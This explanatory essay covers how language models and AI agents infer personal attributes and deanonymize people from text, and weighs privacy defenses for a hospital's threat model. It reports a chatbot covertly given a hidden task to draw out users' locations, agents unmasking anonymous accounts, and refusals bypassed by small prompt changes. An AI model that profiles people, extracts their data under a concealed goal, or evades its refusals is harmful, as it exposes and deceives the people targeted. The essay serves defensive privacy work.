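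A developer could try to protect the commuter by removing from the model any information about where drivers make hook turns. The model would then be less useful to anyone planning a trip to Melbourne, and it would still contain many other local details that reveal where people live. A stranger could also get around the change by pasting in a sentence about Melbourne's traffic rules along with the comment.

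### What the evidence covers

No published study appears to have measured how well a language model deduces attributes from supplied text with and without one of these defenses. The claim that the defenses leave this ability in place therefore rests mainly on the argument above and partly on indirect evidence. The census predictions stayed about as accurate after the government adopted differential privacy, though they came from a simple statistical method, not a language model. Language models are also good at deducing the attributes of invented authors, who have no personal data in the training set for a defense to protect.

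Defenses against attribute inference generally target different parts of the process than differential privacy, deduplication and unlearning do. In *Stop Tracking Me! Proactive Defense Against Attribute Inference Attack in LLMs*, Yan, Liang and colleagues (2026) alter the revealing words in a user's text and induce the model to refuse the inference request. On open models, this cut the accuracy of attribute inference from around 50% to below 5%.

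A direct test would have to account for private training making models less capable. Sinha and colleagues estimate that VaultGemma performs about as well as ordinary models did five years earlier. It scored 11% on trivia questions, compared with 40% for Gemma 3 1B, a model of similar size trained without differential privacy. *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (2026) also found VaultGemma less accurate than Gemma 3 1B when writing about factual topics. On science, their average accuracy scores were 39.5% and 50.4%. The models' training also differed in other ways, so noise may not explain the whole gap.

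VaultGemma may well be worse than a leading model at guessing where the commuter lives, but that would not make the commuter safe, because a stranger can use a better model. Google also hopes to close the gap, and a private model that knows more about the world will probably be better at deducing personal facts. A fair test would compare a private model with an ordinary one that performs equally well on other tasks.

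| Defense | What it acts on | Promise | Effect on the hook-turn deduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Differential privacy | The influence of each training record | One record can multiply the probability of any outcome by at most e^ε, plus δ | No protection; noise may make the model worse at guessing |
| Deduplication | Repeated passages in the training data | No formal guarantee; models reproduce much less repeated text | None expected, since many different documents contain the link |
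| Unlearning | Chosen data, after training | At best, a model equivalent to one that never trained on the data | None, since removing the person's data leaves the link in place |

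## How to write a threat model that covers inference

A threat model states whom a system should protect, from whom, what the attacker can reach, and what counts as a breach. Developers who rely on differential privacy, deduplication or unlearning usually assume a narrow one, in which an attacker studies the trained language model to learn about people in its training data. A hospital that also wants to protect someone like the Melbourne commuter, whose city a model can infer from a comment about traffic, has to answer all four questions differently.

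### Who needs protection

A hospital whose threat model covers inference has to consider not only the people in the training data but also patients who write to its chatbot, patients whose letters or interview transcripts it keeps, and relatives mentioned in any of these texts. A patient who refused to let the hospital train on their records would fall outside a threat model limited to training data, but still needs protection from inference.

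Being careful about one's own posts isn't always enough. In *AI Agents Enable Mass Profiling*, Paleka, Lermen and colleagues (2026) had an AI system write dossiers on consenting volunteers from sources anyone can query online. One dossier correctly named a volunteer's father, which surprised the volunteer because "neither of us ever wrote this publicly".

### Who attacks, and what they can reach

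An attacker needs access to a particular model to extract the data it memorized, but can deduce personal facts from some text with any capable model. An attacker who deduces may never use the hospital's system, in which case how the hospital's vendor trained its model makes no difference to the attack.

The simplest such attacker collects somebody's posts or messages and pastes them into an off-the-shelf model, as in the Reddit study. People could always do this by hand, but slowly. Staab and colleagues spent about 112 hours labelling the Reddit profiles, and they estimate that using the models cost a hundredth as much and took 1/240 of the time. CyberScoop quotes Daniel Paleka as saying that a model can now scan a person's online footprint for signs of nationality, location or employer in "five seconds", for pennies. The text needn't be public. Mireshghallah and Li list several leaks of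 chat logs, including an open DeepSeek database that security researchers found in January 2025, which contained over a million lines of logs.

A more capable attacker runs the chatbot. The user sees a friendly conversation partner, but the operator has given the model a hidden task, such as finding out where the user lives. In each round, the model privately notes what it has deduced so far, then chooses a reply that may draw out more. Staab and colleagues simulated this in 2023 because trying it on real people would have been unethical. GPT-4 played both the chatbot and the users, who were told not to reveal their location, age or sex. Across 224 conversations based on 20 invented profiles, the chatbot's first guesses were right 59.2% of the time.

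That average includes some weak results. The chatbot got sex right 67.9% of the time, not far above the 50% expected from guessing, and age 49.6%. Its 60.3% accuracy on location is more worrying because there are far more possible answers. Real people may reveal more or less than GPT-4 did when it played them. Still, a hospital that buys a chatbot should treat the company running it as a possible attacker, which it would have no reason to do under the narrow threat model.

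The most capable attacker uses AI agents, models that can search the web and use other tools over many steps without supervision. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents could identify the people behind anonymous accounts. They chose 338 users of the technology forum Hacker News who had linked to their own LinkedIn pages. They then gave an agent a description of each user, with names, links and other direct identifiers removed. The agent named 226 users correctly (67%) and 25 incorrectly, and mostly declined to answer for the rest. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4.

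These users had never tried to hide, so the 67% is probably higher than an attacker would achieve against people who guard their identity. A smaller test used people who expected some anonymity. Anthropic had published partly redacted interviews with 125 scientists about how they use AI, and Lermen and colleagues tried to identify 33 who had discussed their past research. They judged that the agent named nine correctly and two incorrectly, but they could not fully verify this. The result is relevant to a hospital that plans to release redacted patient interviews.

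Lermen and colleagues also built a system that matches LinkedIn profiles to a fixed pool of Hacker News accounts. When they set it so that 90% of its answers were correct, it found the right account for about 55% of 987 profiles in a pool of about 89,000 accounts. With a pool of 1,000 accounts, it found 68%. When they set it so that 99% of its answers were correct, it still found 45% in the full pool. An older method, adapted from an attack on anonymous Netflix ratings, found 0.1%.

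Some of this success may come from memorization, since the models had probably trained on Hacker News and Reddit. Lermen and colleagues argue that memorization can't explain everything, because more reasoning improved the results. This evidence is weaker than it looked in February 2026, because Desai and colleagues later found that more reasoning also helps a model recall what it has only weakly memorized. But an agent with web access can look up what it hasn't memorized, so training the model with privacy defenses would not remove the threat.

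Paleka and colleagues then compared agents with professionals. Further figures come from a Chinese news report on the study, 爱范儿's *AI 已经能开盒所有人* (2026). Three private investigators and the AI system each looked into seven volunteers and answered 88 questions set in advance. The investigators, who could use AI tools, worked for about four hours and scored 55% at an average cost of $284. The AI system matched that score for $16 and reached 78% for $70. Seven people is a small sample, and the investigators could not knock on doors or phone anyone, as they might in a normal case.

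The researchers also produced longer dossiers on about 140 people for around $100 each, a price at which an attacker no longer needs a special reason to investigate someone. Of the 89 volunteers who read theirs in full, 80% found at least one item that shocked them, and 27% thought the contents could seriously harm them or people close to them.

### What counts as success

Under the narrow threat model, an attacker succeeds by making the model reveal something about its training data. If the threat model also covers text supplied to the model, the assessor has to distinguish between deducing an attribute, identifying a person and finding a published fact. The volunteers' dossiers contained all three. The system deduced one volunteer's home address from the family's email domain, which encoded the street and number. The volunteer believed that no website listed the address. The system connected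 another volunteer to an anonymous social media account. It reported that a third volunteer's father had disappeared years ago, which most of that volunteer's friends didn't know.

A single attribute may not identify anyone. Millions of people live in Melbourne, so GPT-4's guess that the commuter lives there leaves the commuter anonymous. Several attributes together can identify a person. Lermen and colleagues cite a well-known finding that zip code, birth date and gender together single out 87% of the US population. Inferring attributes and identifying the person can still be separate tasks. In *Automated Profile Inference with Language Model Agents*, four cooperating agents built profiles automatically, with a reported accuracy of 85–92%, but according to Lermen and colleagues, the researchers still searched LinkedIn by hand to link those profiles to real people.

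The two tasks also need different measures. For attributes, studies usually report accuracy. For identification, they report recall, the share of findable people whom the attacker correctly names, and precision, the share of the attacker's answers that are correct. Precision depends on how many targets can be found at all. Lermen and colleagues give the formula

precision = πT / (πT + πW + (1 − π)F)

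Here π is the share of targets who have a match in the pool. For those targets, T is how often the system picks the right match and W is how often it picks a wrong one. F is how often the system names someone for a target who has no match.

Suppose T is 50%, W is 5% and F is 1%. If every target has a match, 91% of the answers are correct. If only one target in a hundred has a match, precision falls to 32%, because most of the answers are now about people who aren't in the pool. The attacker can restore precision by answering only when the system is very confident. Lermen and colleagues estimate that even if just one target in 10,000 has a match, their system could find about 9% of those matches at 90% precision. Such estimates are noisy when matches are rare, but they suggest that hiding in a very large crowd protects most people but not everyone.

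Courts have sometimes treated finding a published fact as a privacy breach. In 2014 the EU's highest court ordered Google to remove a 1998 newspaper notice about a man's debt from its search results. The notice was lawful and public, but the court reasoned that search engines make such details easy to collect. Pet names are common answers to password-recovery questions, and Mireshghallah and Li give a smaller example in which ChatGPT's research tool found the name of someone's cat in a comment hidden in a web page's code.

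Wrong answers can be harmful too. Of the volunteers who read their dossiers, 97% found at least one error. The system mistook a family cat's Facebook account for a volunteer's sister. It also wrongly accused someone of exaggerating their achievements, which that person said could end a career. Readers are more likely to believe a false claim when it sits among thousands of true words. A threat model that counts only correct guesses would miss these harms.

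### Where research has concentrated

Mireshghallah and Li divided privacy incidents involving language models into five kinds. They reviewed 1,322 AI privacy papers published at eight leading conferences between 2016 and 2025 and counted how many dealt with each kind.

| Kind of incident | How the information gets out | Share of papers |
|---|---|---|
| Training-data leakage | The model repeats what it memorized | 48.4% |
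| Direct chat leakage | A breach, a policy or a court order exposes conversations | 43.6% |
| Indirect attribute inference | The model deduces attributes from text or images | 5.8% |
| Indirect chat and context leakage | An agent or connected tool passes on private material | 2.0% |
| Direct attribute aggregation | The model gathers scattered public facts | 0.2% |

The researchers defined the categories themselves, and GPT-4.1 assigned the labels, with 96% accuracy on a sample of 50 papers. Other researchers might define the categories differently, but the 5.8% probably overstates the work on deducing personal facts from text, as in the hook-turn example, because it includes studies on working out where photos were taken. It also includes many studies from before 2024 that tried to hide attributes in the numerical representations of text used by older systems. The count ends before the two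 large agent studies of 2026.

The number of papers on a privacy risk doesn't measure how dangerous it is. Mireshghallah and Li argue that the neglected risks are more pressing, and that researchers have exaggerated the risk from text that a model saw only a few times in its original training. But they take fine-tuning seriously, and cite work in which it raised memorization rates from 0–5% to 60–75%. A hospital that fine-tunes a model on patient records therefore needs the narrow threat model as well as the wider one.

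### Defenses that act on the text or the answer

Some defenses do target deduction, by changing the text before an attacker gets it or by stopping the model from answering. You can find most of their weaknesses by asking whether they still work if the attacker picks the model, and whether they work if the attacker already has the original text.

The standard approach is to delete names, places, dates and similar details. Staab and colleagues did this to the Reddit comments with a commercial Microsoft tool in 2023, and GPT-4's accuracy on location fell only from about 86% to 55%. Deletion helped most where people had nearly stated the fact. Across the tested attributes, accuracy fell from 85.0% to 43.9% for the easiest labels, but only from 69.2% to 61.5% for the hardest. Very few labels were that hard. A tool like this would remove "Melbourne" from a comment and leave "hook turn". Deletion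 doesn't depend on the attacker's model refusing requests, but a better model can infer more from the clues that remain.

People can also rewrite their own messages. Mireshghallah and Li describe Rescriber, a browser extension in which a small model on the user's computer highlights personal details before the user sends a message to a chatbot. They report that it performs about as well as GPT-4o, and that users valued simply seeing what it flagged. But finding personal details is easier than judging what a stranger could deduce from the rest. The commuter complaining about traffic, for example, had no reason to think that the name of a turn would reveal a city.

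Language models are good at spotting such clues, so they can also rewrite them. Yan and colleagues include a rewriting step, called TRACE, in their defense TRACE-RPS. In tests with Llama 2 13B as the attacker's model, TRACE lowered the attacker's accuracy for all eight attributes. It worked less well for attributes with few possible values, such as sex and income level, because an attacker can still make a usable guess. Lermen and colleagues consider rewriting by language models a better-targeted defense than older methods, but note that some revealing content survives it.

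The second step, RPS, makes the attacker's model refuse, which protects even attributes such as sex and income. With both steps in place, open models made very few correct guesses. But the attacker sees the refusal and can try another model, and a user can't know which models strangers will use. Rewriting a comment, with or without RPS, also doesn't help if somebody copied the original years ago.

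Adding noise to the text defends against a different attacker, the chatbot's operator. In Split-N-Denoise, a system Mireshghallah and Li describe, the user's device adds random noise to what it sends to the operator and corrects for that noise in what comes back. This gives the supplied text a form of differential privacy, which private training does not. It could limit what the operator learns, if the operator agrees to use it. It can't protect a forum post, which has to be readable, because anyone who can read the post can paste it into a model.

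Users could instead post false details. 爱范儿 reports that Paleka and colleagues tried this with one volunteer, changing details such as birth year and home town and thanking an invented girlfriend in a paper's acknowledgements. The AI system detected that the person was deliberately obscuring the facts. Only the invented girlfriend had any effect, and checking her story used 5% more of the system's budget. One volunteer isn't much evidence, but an agent that compares many sources should be harder to fool than a model that reads a single profile.

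Model providers can train their models to refuse requests to infer personal facts. In the 2023 Reddit tests, Meta's Llama 2 models refused none of the requests, Anthropic's refused 2.8% and Google's refused 10.7%. Many of Google's refusals involved comments on subjects such as domestic violence, which may have set off a different safety filter. Comparable rates for the leading models of late 2026 don't appear to have been published. In the 2026 test on interviews with scientists, 22 of the 33 attempts ended without a name, but that figure combines refusals with cases where the agent couldn't tell.

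Public support for refusals seems fairly strong, at least among people who have seen what the agents can do. In the dossier study, 42% of participants thought AI assistants should usually refuse to profile people, and 14% thought they should usually help. But it is hard to make refusals reliable. Lermen and colleagues are pessimistic because their system divides the work into summarizing, searching and ranking, which all look like normal requests. In a blog post about the study, *Large-Scale Online Deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen says that agents sometimes refused but that small changes to the prompt got around this. He adds that an attacker can remove the safeguards from an open model and run it where no provider is monitoring its use.

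*Cheap Date?* (Francis, Bright and Gallacher, 2026) tested whether AI agents could run romance scams in a simulated setting. The leading models' safeguards held up well, but mid-sized open models were capable enough to run the scams and could cut their cost by more than 90%. Inferring a city from a comment is much simpler than sustaining a false romance, so an attacker whose request is refused by one model should have little trouble finding another that will do it.

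Limits on access to the text work the same way whichever model the attacker uses. Lermen and colleagues suggest that platforms cap how fast anyone can download user data, detect automated collection and restrict bulk exports. These measures can't protect text already in circulation, and they also hinder honest researchers. A hospital has more control than a public forum. It can delete chat logs sooner, let fewer people export them, run a smaller model on its own machines so no outside company sees the conversations, and decide not to publish patient interviews.
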